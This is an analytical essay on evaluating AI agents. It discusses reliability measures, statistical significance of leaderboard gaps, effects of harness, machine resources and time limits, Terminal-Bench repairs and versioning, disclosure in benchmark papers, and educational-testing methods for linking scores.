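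Khanal and colleagues rank models by pass@1 on the longest tasks and call this a "reliability rank". But a model that always solves the same half of those tasks would get the same rank as one with a 50% chance of solving each. Their "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance of results on longer tasks by that on shorter ones, is not much better as a measure of consistency. They found that it was highest for the strongest models and called it a sign of capability. But the variance of pass-or-fail results is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so the factor changes with the pass rates. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of attempts in the shorter half and 83.2% in the longer half, which alone implies a factor of 2.4, compared with the measured 2.6.

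### A profile instead of one number

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on twelve measures in four groups. They draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't judge a system by its average success.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same |
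| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results |

They measure outcome consistency by averaging $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the observed pass rate on task $t$. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1 on that task, and one that passes half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the steady agent from the earlier example would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.04.

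Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, which inflates this measure. Five attempts by the erratic agent often come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance, so its expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.04. The measure also depends on accuracy, although they say their measures are independent of it. If the erratic agent's success rate improved from 60% to 90% on every task, its consistency would rise from 0.04 to 0.64.

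One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent across repeated runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several did worse when a request was reworded.

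Predictability improved in one respect, as recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The railway would therefore know that about one refund in ten needs checking, but not which one.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. That is sensible, but averaging the other three can also hide an important weakness. For example, a company that sends a model's doubtful cases to staff needs good predictability above all, and a high consistency score won't make up for poor predictability.

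Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The two agents at 60% support this argument. The profiles may not carry over to other setups, because each benchmark used a single harness and a language model judged safety.

### Is 79.2% better than 78.8%?

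*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a gap between published scores shows that one agent is better. Its running example is two leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified that scored 79.2% and 78.8%, which is 396 and 394 successes on 500 tasks.

The tester first states which agent the score describes, including its harness, which population of tasks it covers, and who decides whether the agent succeeded. Changing only the judge can change which agent ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent episodes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by experts' verdicts, but GPT-4o ranked first by those of a GPT-4o-mini judge.

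The population of tasks matters because a benchmark's mix is rarely the one a reader cares about. Suppose the railway's test has 80 ticket changes and 20 refunds. Agent X completes 72 changes and 8 refunds, and agent Y completes 68 changes and 11 refunds, so X leads by 80 to 79. If the railway handles as many refunds as changes, it should weight the two equally. X then scores 65% (the average of 90% and 40%) and Y scores 70% (the average of 85% and 55%). In general, for an agent $a$ with pass rate $\hat p_{a,x}$ on tasks of type $x$, the reweighted score is

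$$\hat\psi(a) = \sum_x \pi_x\, \hat p_{a,x},$$

where $\pi_x$ is the share of type $x$ in the population of interest.

Huang also calculates how much the task mix must shift for X to lose its lead. X is 5 points ahead on changes and 15 behind on refunds, so its lead disappears once refunds make up 25% of the tasks instead of 20%. A lead that such a small shift can erase is weak evidence that X is the better agent.

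Next, the tester checks that both agents attempted every type of task in that population, because reweighting can't make up for missing data. In AgentRewardBench, Llama 3.3 had no episodes on VisualWebArena, one of the component benchmarks, so a fair comparison of all four agents couldn't include that benchmark. When an agent has no data for a type of task, the tester must either leave out that type and say so, or report that the data don't support the comparison.

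Finally, the tester computes the gap and a 95% interval around it. Huang declares a winner only if the interval excludes zero and the gap is at least two points. The two-point margin is a convention for when nobody has worked out how large a gap would justify switching agents. A company should set a higher margin if switching is expensive.

The SWE-bench pair fails both conditions. According to a rule of thumb that Wang checked on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of a gap between two agents is about

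$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{500}} = 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

The interval around the gap of 0.4 points therefore runs from about −3.2 to 4.0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a true gap of 0.4 points on the same 500 tasks would take about 220 runs per agent.

The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. SWE-bench Verified draws unequal numbers of tasks from 12 software projects. When Huang gave each project equal weight, a submission built on Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while one built on Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and moved ahead. The new gap is only 1.2 points, so it doesn't establish the second submission as the better agent either.

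Huang then compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, with the projects weighted equally. Five pairs had a clear winner, and the result for a sixth depended on the weighting. The other 39 were "underpowered", meaning that the interval for the difference included zero or the gap was below two points. Even the five clear results need caution, because with 45 comparisons at the 95% level, about two would look significant by chance if all ten agents were equally good. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, they all included zero.

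The published data can't separate the ten agents, though they may still differ in ability. Weighting projects equally probably adds to the uncertainty, since a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many. By Wang's rule, two named agents near 79% need to be about 3.6 points apart on the original mix of tasks for the interval for their difference to exclude zero.

The number of attempts allowed can change a score by far more than any of these gaps. Huang compared pass@1 with pass@4 for four agents on τ²-Bench, averaged over its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Allowing four attempts raised their scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. If one developer reported pass@4 and another reported pass@1, the first agent could appear almost 20 points better even if the two were equally good.

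## What the score belongs to: model, harness, machine and budget

The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, lists two leading models of mid-2026 in two harnesses each.

| Model | In its developer's harness | In Terminus 2, the benchmark's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead when each model runs in its developer's harness, but 2.2 points behind when both run in Terminus 2. Each Terminal-Bench score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither lead is reliable. But larger leads can also reverse when the harness changes, and then which model is better depends on the harness.

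### Two choices behind a score

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that people use that phrase for several quantities. Which one a score measures depends on two choices by the tester. The candidate boundary determines whether the tester is comparing models alone or complete systems of model and harness. The condition policy determines whether the tester fixes, matches or deliberately varies everything outside that boundary. Any unplanned difference outside the boundary is a confound.

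$S(m,h,c)$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ under outside conditions $c$, such as the machine, the budget and the verifier. The choices of model and harness allow three kinds of claim.

| Subject of the claim | Scores the tester needs | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models | $S(m_1,h_0,c_0)$ and $S(m_2,h_0,c_0)$ | In this reference setup, model 1 outperformed model 2 |
| Complete systems | $S(m_1,h_1,c_0)$ and $S(m_2,h_2,c_0)$ | Under these external rules, system 1 outperformed system 2 |
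| Robustness | $S(m,h,c)$ for every $c$ in a set chosen in advance | Across these conditions, the score ranged from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$ |

Robustness can be a property of a model or of a complete system. To test a model's robustness, the tester can vary the harness or the prompt and see whether the model's score holds up. A complete system includes its prompt, so changing the prompt makes it a different candidate.

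If a railway has written its own booking software and wants to choose a model for it, it needs to compare models using that software as the reference harness. If it is buying a finished product, it needs to compare systems. The leaderboard's Terminus 2 column is only indirect evidence for either purpose.

It is hard to hold everything but the model fixed. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires the tester to mark every property of a tool as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual format for describing tools, so the same tool may need two descriptions. A provider's content filter can also block a request before the model receives it, and a tester who looks only at final answers will count the block as the model's failure.

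### Objections to the scheme

A common harness may suit one model better than another, and it gives no credit to a team that builds a better harness. To give that credit, Zhu, Sun and colleagues propose separate leaderboards, one for models in a fixed harness and one for systems that use their own harnesses. They accept that a reference harness isn't neutral, but write that it needn't be, as long as the report describes the harness and limits its claim to that harness.

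That is honest, but the result then applies only to a harness that few people may use. A better approach, from their robustness category, is to repeat the model comparison in several harnesses. A lead that holds in five harnesses is much better evidence about the model than a lead in one.

Another proposal is to use a popular product such as Claude Code as the reference harness, because people work with it. But its developers may have tuned it to one model, so testing another model in it partly measures that model's compatibility with the product. Products are still fine as candidates in a comparison of whole systems.

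Some critics say that sealed test environments leave out what makes real work hard. Zhu, Sun and colleagues reply that comparing models requires matched conditions, not identical runs. They add that systems can be compared on live websites if every candidate has the same tasks, access and budget.

The remaining three objections are that single-step tests, shared testing software and the Model Context Protocol each already solve the problem. Single-step tests can check prerequisites such as planning, but not how an agent handles the results of its own actions. Shared software can run any of these comparisons, so the tester still has to choose one. The protocol standardises connections to tools but leaves memory, retries and budgets to each developer.

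### How much the harness matters

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Code checks the files and records the agent leaves behind and gives a score out of 100, with partial credit. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

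| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 25.9 |

Qwen beats Gemma by almost 6 points in OpenCode and loses to it by almost 27 in Goose. No single number for "the effect of Goose" can describe both. To measure how well a particular model and harness fit together, Yao and colleagues calculate

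$$I_{mh} = \bar Q_{mh} - \bar Q_{m\cdot} - \bar Q_{\cdot h} + \bar Q_{\cdot\cdot},$$

where $\bar Q_{mh}$ is the score of the pair, $\bar Q_{m\cdot}$ the model's average over harnesses, $\bar Q_{\cdot h}$ the harness's average over models, and $\bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}$ the average of everything. Kimi-K3 averages 66.0, Claude Code 65.9 and the whole table 65.0, so one would expect the pair to score 66.9. It scored 60.0, about 7 points below expectation.

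The same figures show why nobody can credit a system's lead to its model. Kimi-K3 in OpenCode beats GLM-5.3 in Claude Code by 0.8 points. With the outside conditions held the same, that difference splits into a change of model and a change of harness:

$$S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_2,h_2) = \underbrace{S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_2,h_1)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{S(m_2,h_1)-S(m_2,h_2)}_{\text{harness}}.$$

Here the model part is 69.5 − 70.3 = −0.8 and the harness part is 70.3 − 68.7 = 1.6. If the models are compared in Claude Code instead, the model part is −8.7 and the harness part is 9.5. GLM-5.3 scores higher in both harnesses, yet the system containing it scores lower. The size of the model part depends on which harness the tester uses to measure it.

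Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise, because each combination ran only once and the best and worst of seven noisy scores tend to lie far apart. If chance moves each score by 1.5 points, as is typical for SWE-bench Verified, seven equally good harnesses would still spread over about 4 points. Consistent with this, when Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others, the average score changed by at most 0.14 points compared with using one harness for all models. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. So for most of these models, a custom choice of harness helps complete more tasks but hardly affects partial credit.

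The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on nine benchmarks, using several harnesses. Narayanan reports that on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct. Using either harness for every model would therefore have favoured one company. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of 24. Although the leaderboard covers 21,730 episodes, only three of its benchmarks had two usable harnesses, so its evidence about harnesses is limited.

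On the leaderboard, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 to run on Online Mind2Web, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored within two points of it. Narayanan presents this as an effect of the harness, but the model also changed, so the comparison is between whole systems rather than harnesses alone.

### The machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied only the computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

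Each episode runs in a container, a sealed-off share of a computer. A container has two memory settings: the amount the computer reserves for it and the amount at which the computer shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief spike above that figure ended the episode. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes. Anthropic then tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

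| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3 times that amount | 2.1% | No reliable change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the crashed episodes would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the agents were now solving tasks in ways that a smaller machine doesn't allow. In one task, fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

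Testing on a small machine favours methods that use few resources, while testing on a large one favours agents that use heavy tools well. Anthropic considers both legitimate but wants testers to report which they ran, and advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match. That threshold comes mainly from one benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. A benchmark with more demanding tasks could need a wider margin. Chance variation between runs adds further uncertainty.

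### Repairing a third of Terminal-Bench

A score also depends on the tasks, which people take to be fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat it before release, but an audit in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks.

Their method used AI agents in three roles. One gathered user complaints and records of earlier runs, another proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions. The agents found 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired and flagged about 15 others that the maintainers left alone. This comparison isn't an independent test of the method, because the maintainers used its output to help decide which tasks to repair.

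In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the verifier. Twelve relied on a website or software package that had changed after release. Eight had a faulty environment, often with too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one defect. The repaired version is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

A defect in the environment can hurt one harness in particular. Before an earlier set of repairs by the AI company Z.ai, the tasks lacked a small system program, and its absence crashed Claude Code. Fixing this and similar problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, before Z.ai corrected any instructions.

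Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions. The accuracy gain of more than 10 points in their summary is the largest gain by any agent. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports it as 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which also rose three places according to Buchanan and colleagues. The pass rates for individual tasks imply an average gain of about 4 points, and the two weakest agents' scores fell. Most of the average gain comes from five tasks with overly strict or unclear verification. The pass rate on one of them rose from 5% to 80%.

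Ten of the repaired tasks became harder to pass. In one, a fault had left the verifier with nothing to compare the agents' work against, so it accepted wrong answers. The task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

The ranking changed much less than the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the versions. This suggests that the old leaderboard could tell strong agents from weak ones. But the correlation is high partly because the two versions share 61 unrepaired tasks and the agents ranged widely in ability. It is weak evidence about whether the 28 repaired tasks alone would rank the agents as before, and it doesn't establish the order of two agents with adjacent ranks.

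### Is speed part of the capability?

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a time limit, and over half of the failed attempts in the study ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, though the two ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests with time limits up to 32 times as long.

At the normal time limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus 2. With the longer limit, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage therefore came mostly from solving tasks faster. The smaller open-weight models, however, levelled off at a lower share of tasks solved no matter how much time they had.

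The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar jump, from 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with standard limits to 92.1% with the latest task repairs and a four-hour limit. Because the tasks and the time limit both changed, the two scores can't show how much each change contributed.

One argument for treating speed as a nuisance variable is that it depends partly on the server. Suppose an agent has to write 90,000 tokens to finish a task. This takes 30 minutes on a server that produces 50 tokens a second and 15 minutes on one that produces 100. With a 20-minute limit, the same model in the same harness fails on the slower server and passes on the faster one. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it hasn't measured the effect.

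But Ms Lind can change her Saver ticket only before departure. If she writes at eight o'clock about the 09:10, an agent that needs three hours can't do the job, whatever makes it slow. The agent can also cause the delay itself, by repeating searches or writing far more than it needs to.

The time limit should therefore depend on the job. If the job has a real deadline, the tester should enforce it and describe the result as the score of the whole system, including the server. Otherwise, it is better to set a limit that agents rarely reach and report time and cost beside the score. When comparing models, a limit on tokens or steps is fairer than a limit on time. It also helps to tell the agent how long it has, as Terminal-Bench has done since version 3.0, so that it can plan.

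Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Generous limits can hide large differences in token use, though. In their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### When a benchmark changes

Version 4.0 also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. Some tasks in 3.0 had been failing because the budget was too small for the work, as a reviewer explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). The Terminal-Bench team now uses the version number to show which old results are still valid after changes like these, with a separate rule for each position in $x.y.z$.

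| Number that goes up | What changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | What the agent meets: tasks, instructions, tools, data, time or memory | Rerun the agent |
| $y$ | The verifier only | Regrade the saved work |
| $z$ | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions, fixing a moving dependency in place | Reuse the result |

The revision became 4.0 instead of 3.1 because it changed the agents' resources and the set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page now mentions a Terminal-Bench 4.1, which should need no reruns under this numbering rule.

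Each task also has its own version number, and the largest change to any task determines how the benchmark's number changes. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that this lets the maintainers update a leaderboard by rerunning only the tasks that need it. They can regrade runs because, since 3.0, the agent and the verifier have worked in separate containers and the agent's final files have been stored.

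For the repairs in version 2.1, the rule would have meant rerunning 17 tasks, regrading 6 and reusing the results of the other 66. This would have saved about four fifths of the cost but kept some wrong results. The task whose verifier had nothing to compare against is listed as a repair to the reference solution only, so the rule would have reused its results even though the repair changed which answers passed. Reusing results is also risky after a changing dependency is pinned, since the old runs may have used a different version. The label must depend on how the repair affects scores, which can be checked by rerunning a few agents.

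The same kind of check can link two versions of a benchmark. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend running the same few agents, called anchors, on both. Suppose three anchors score 50%, 60% and 70% on the old version and 54%, 64% and 74% on the new one. An agent that scored 66% on the old version would probably score about 70% on the new one. This estimate is useful if nobody can rerun the agent because its developer has withdrawn the model. If the anchors' scores shift by different amounts or the anchors change order, the versions need separate rankings.

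The 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested form such a bridge between versions 2.0 and 2.1. The line that best fits their scores is

$$\text{score on 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on 2.0},$$

which turns 60% into 64.5%. For broad comparisons that works. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two agents below 40% fell when the line predicts a rise of over 3 points. An error of 7 points is larger than most of the gaps on a leaderboard, so an agent that can run again should run again.

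Scores on 2.1 can't be converted to scores on 3.0, because 3.0 has new and much harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 dropped by 50 points, from 83.8% to 33.8%, and Grok 4.5 dropped by 61.5, from 79.3% to 17.8%. Grok 4.5 was narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the old version and 3.3 points behind it on the new one. The team rightly treats the two versions as separate leaderboards.

A link between two benchmarks also holds only for the kind of candidate that was run on both. If these anchors were complete systems, the link doesn't show how the models would compare in a shared harness.

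### What benchmark papers disclose

All of this depends on testers reporting what they ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. The scores came from different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether they were comparable.

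They read the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four single-step ones, and scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five criteria.

| What the paper discloses | Agent benchmarks | Single-step benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
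| Average over papers | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper fully specified its harness and environment. The most common omission was the container image's fingerprint, a code that changes if anything in the image changes. Several papers gave only the image's name, which its owner can later attach to different contents.

The cost row exaggerates the contrast. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave a single-step paper full marks for reporting what it cost to train models, but gave SWE-bench zero for reporting training costs without the cost of running the test. A clear gap remains without that row, with averages of 0.47 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the single-step papers. Leaving out the harness row would widen the gap, because the agent papers did slightly better on it than on average. This contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the harness row lowers the agent papers' average.

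Only one person scored the papers, and twelve is a small sample. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, several of them from 2023 and 2024. The later reports that people quote when they compare agents may disclose more about their harnesses.

### The shorter list for a single-step score

A single-step score has conditions too, but there are fewer of them.

| Condition | Single-step score | Agent score |
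|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt, temperature | Affects one answer | Affects every step |
| Provider's errors and limits on output | Can spoil one answer | Can end an episode or send it another way |
| Grading method | Matters | Matters |
| Tools, memory and retry rules | Absent | Matter |
| Memory and processors for the agent's work | Absent | Matter |
| Websites and software packages | Absent | Matter if the task uses them |

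Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, using the different prompts and temperatures found in popular testing programs. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, and repeating a single setting produced about as much variation, so the range is not evidence that the wording matters. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

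Even with the shorter list, single-step scores aren't safe to copy from one report to another. Epoch AI also ran open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error and counted any that still failed as wrong. For the scores it publishes, it normally makes sure no errors remain. Retrying is harder when testing an agent, because the agent may already have charged Ms Lind's card before a request fails, and restarting the episode without restoring the database would then charge her twice.

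## What each kind of comparison requires

System A answers 85% of the questions about refund rules correctly and issues 50% of refunds correctly. Concluding that it is worse at acting than at knowing assumes that the two tests have the same floor and ceiling, that they are equally difficult, and that a point on one is equivalent to a point on the other. A tester can check the floors and ceilings and correct for any differences, but the other two assumptions are much harder to justify.

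### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

The floor of a test is the score of a candidate with none of the capability, and the ceiling is the score of a perfect candidate. If each question has four options, blind guessing scores 25%. Suppose system A knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.85, \qquad \text{so } k = 0.80.$$

On the refund test, suppose an agent that does nothing passes 20% of the jobs, and another 10% are so badly broken that no agent can pass them. The usable range then runs from 20% to 90%. In general, a score $s$ on a test with floor $f$ and ceiling $c$ becomes

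$$s' = \frac{s-f}{c-f},$$

which turns 50% into 30/70, or 43%. The corrected gap is 37 points instead of 35, so floors and ceilings don't explain it.

Both corrections rest on assumptions. If the system can always rule out two of the four options, it guesses right half the time, and the same 85% means that it knows only 70% of the answers. The refund correction assumes that system A passed every job that the idle agent passes. Real agents can fail such jobs, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench. Suppose that the idle agent passes 20 out of 100 jobs and system A passed only 10 of those 20. System A must then have passed 40 of the 70 ordinary jobs, which is 57%. A tester who has the result of every job should count the passes on those 70.

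The formula can give impossible scores. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 35% and the idle agent scored 38%, so the formula gives GPT-4o −5%. If the 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated to be broken were counted as impossible, the best model's 80.3% would become 115%. Such scores show that the assumed floor or ceiling is wrong for those agents.

### Two percentages without a common unit

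The 80% is a share of the questions and the 43% is a share of the jobs, so both depend on which questions and jobs the tester chose to include. Suppose the tester adds 70 simple jobs, such as looking up the status of a refund, and system A passes them all. Its corrected refund score rises to 100 out of 140, or 71%. If the tester also drops 60 easy questions that the system knows, its score on the questions falls to 20 out of 40, or 50%. The system now looks better at acting than at knowing, although it hasn't changed.

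No formula can remove this dependence, because there is no natural point at which a question and a job are equally hard. The comparison therefore needs an outside reference. A matched comparison provides one because both scores are based on the same cases.

A group of other candidates can also serve as a reference. Schools do this with batteries, which are sets of tests in different subjects that the same pupils take. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a standard handbook on educational testing, Moses (2025) explains that testers set up the scales of a battery in the same way to show a pupil's relative strengths and weaknesses. Among the railway's five systems, the average was 90% on the questions and 60% on refunds. System A is about 1.5 standard deviations below average on both, so compared with the other four, it is no worse at handling refunds than at answering questions.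 That conclusion depends on the group. If the railway added five systems with special training in refunds, system A would fall further behind on refunds without having changed.

The railway could also compare the scores with its own requirements. If it needs 98% on the questions and 90% on refunds, system A falls further short on refunds than on the questions. That is useful to the railway, but a company with different requirements might find the opposite.

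### What survives a change of scale

Even on one test, the size of a change depends on how the tester expresses it. Suppose longer tasks lower one model's score from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 45%. The second model loses more percentage points (15 versus 10), but the first has the larger proportional increase in errors, because its error rate doubles from 10% to 20% while the second's rises from 40% to 55%.

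| Measure | 90% to 80% | 60% to 45% | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 15 | The weaker model |
| Share of successes lost | 11% | 25% | The weaker model |
| Increase in failures | 100% | 38% | The stronger model |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.61 | The stronger model |

The log-odds of a pass rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a move from 98% to 99% is much larger than one from 50% to 51%. Many statistical models of test scores use it.

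Percentage points are the right measure for a railway that pays for each failed refund, because 15 more failures per 100 customers cost more than 10. But someone who wants to know which model lost more ability has no such reason to prefer one row of the table. Moses recounts the distinction that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew in 1946 between ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any transformation that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is being measured, so only linear transformations are allowed. A pass rate gives the exact share of tasks completed, but it is hard to defend as more than an ordinal measure of ability.

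Education researchers have had this problem with scales that track pupils from one school year to the next. Moses reports that in the 1980s, scales built with one family of statistical models often showed pupils' scores moving closer together in later school years, as if weaker pupils were catching up. Scales built by other methods showed a different pattern of growth, and researchers never settled why the scores had converged. For the same reason, a claim that weak AI models are catching up with strong ones, or that long tasks lower weak models' scores more, should be checked on more than one scale.

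Some conclusions hold on every scale. If one fall contains another, as a fall from 90% to 45% contains one from 80% to 60%, it is at least as large under any order-preserving transformation $g$:

$$a \ge c > d \ge b \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(a)-g(b) \ge g(c)-g(d).$$

The two falls in the table don't overlap, so their order can go either way.

A reversal in the order of two models is even more robust, because stretching each set of scores differently doesn't change which model is ahead. On EvoCode-Bench, Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.7 by 2.2 points when both started from the reference solution, but trailed when each built on its own work. This reversal might not appear in a rerun, since the 2.2-point lead is small.

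The transformation also has to apply to the final score, because rescaling partial-credit task scores before averaging can change the order of the agents. For example, an agent that scores 50 on each of two tasks averages 50, ahead of an agent that scores 0 and 90 and averages 45. Squaring every task score preserves the order on each task but changes the averages to 2,500 and 4,050, which puts the second agent ahead. Pass-or-fail marks avoid this problem because they have no intermediate values whose spacing could change.

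### Kinds of linking

For about a century, schools and governments have wanted to compare scores from different tests. *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) describes ways to do this and warns that statistics cannot make all tests comparable. *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) distinguishes five types of linking and argues that the conclusions a link supports depend on the tests as well as the method. *Technical Aspects of Links* (National Research Council, 1999) builds on both, and its definitions apply to AI tests as follows.

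| Kind of link | What it needs | What it gives | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one test, built to the same plan and given under the same conditions | Interchangeable scores | Two sets of refund jobs drawn at random from one pool |
| Calibration | The same capability, but a different length or difficulty | A common scale, with different margins of error | A 50-job version of a 500-job test |
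| Projection | The same candidates on both tests | A forecast in one direction | PACE's forecasts of agent scores |
| Statistical moderation | Only the two sets of scores | A rough match between similar positions in each set | Treating the top tenth on each test as equal |
| Social moderation | Judges who know both tests | A rough match between standards | Experts choosing a pass mark for each test |

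The difference between aligning two scales and forecasting is easy to miss, because the formulas are almost the same. Let the question scores $x$ have mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$, let the refund scores have $\mu_Y$ and $\sigma_Y$, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Then

$$\text{aligned score} = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X), \qquad \text{forecast} = \mu_Y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X).$$

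Suppose scores on the questions have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 4 points, scores on the refunds have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and the correlation between them is 0.6. A system that scores 94% on the questions has an aligned refund score of 68%, because both scores are one standard deviation above the mean. Its forecast refund score is lower, at 64.8%, because systems that do unusually well on one test tend to do less unusually well on the other. The same effect applies when forecasting in the other direction, so a system that scores 64.8% on the refunds has a forecast of 91.4% on the questions, not 94%.

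Anyone can calculate an aligned score, whatever the tests measure. The National Research Council's committee describes an extreme case, a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test. The formula would produce scores, but nobody could say what they meant.

### Why the US didn't link its school tests

That example comes from the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* of *Uncommon Measures* (1999). After President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests, some opponents suggested linking existing state and commercial tests instead. Congress asked the Council whether one scale could connect these tests with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. The committee concluded that this wasn't feasible for the full range of tests, and that reducing the number of tests helped little unless they were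 already very similar in content, format and use.

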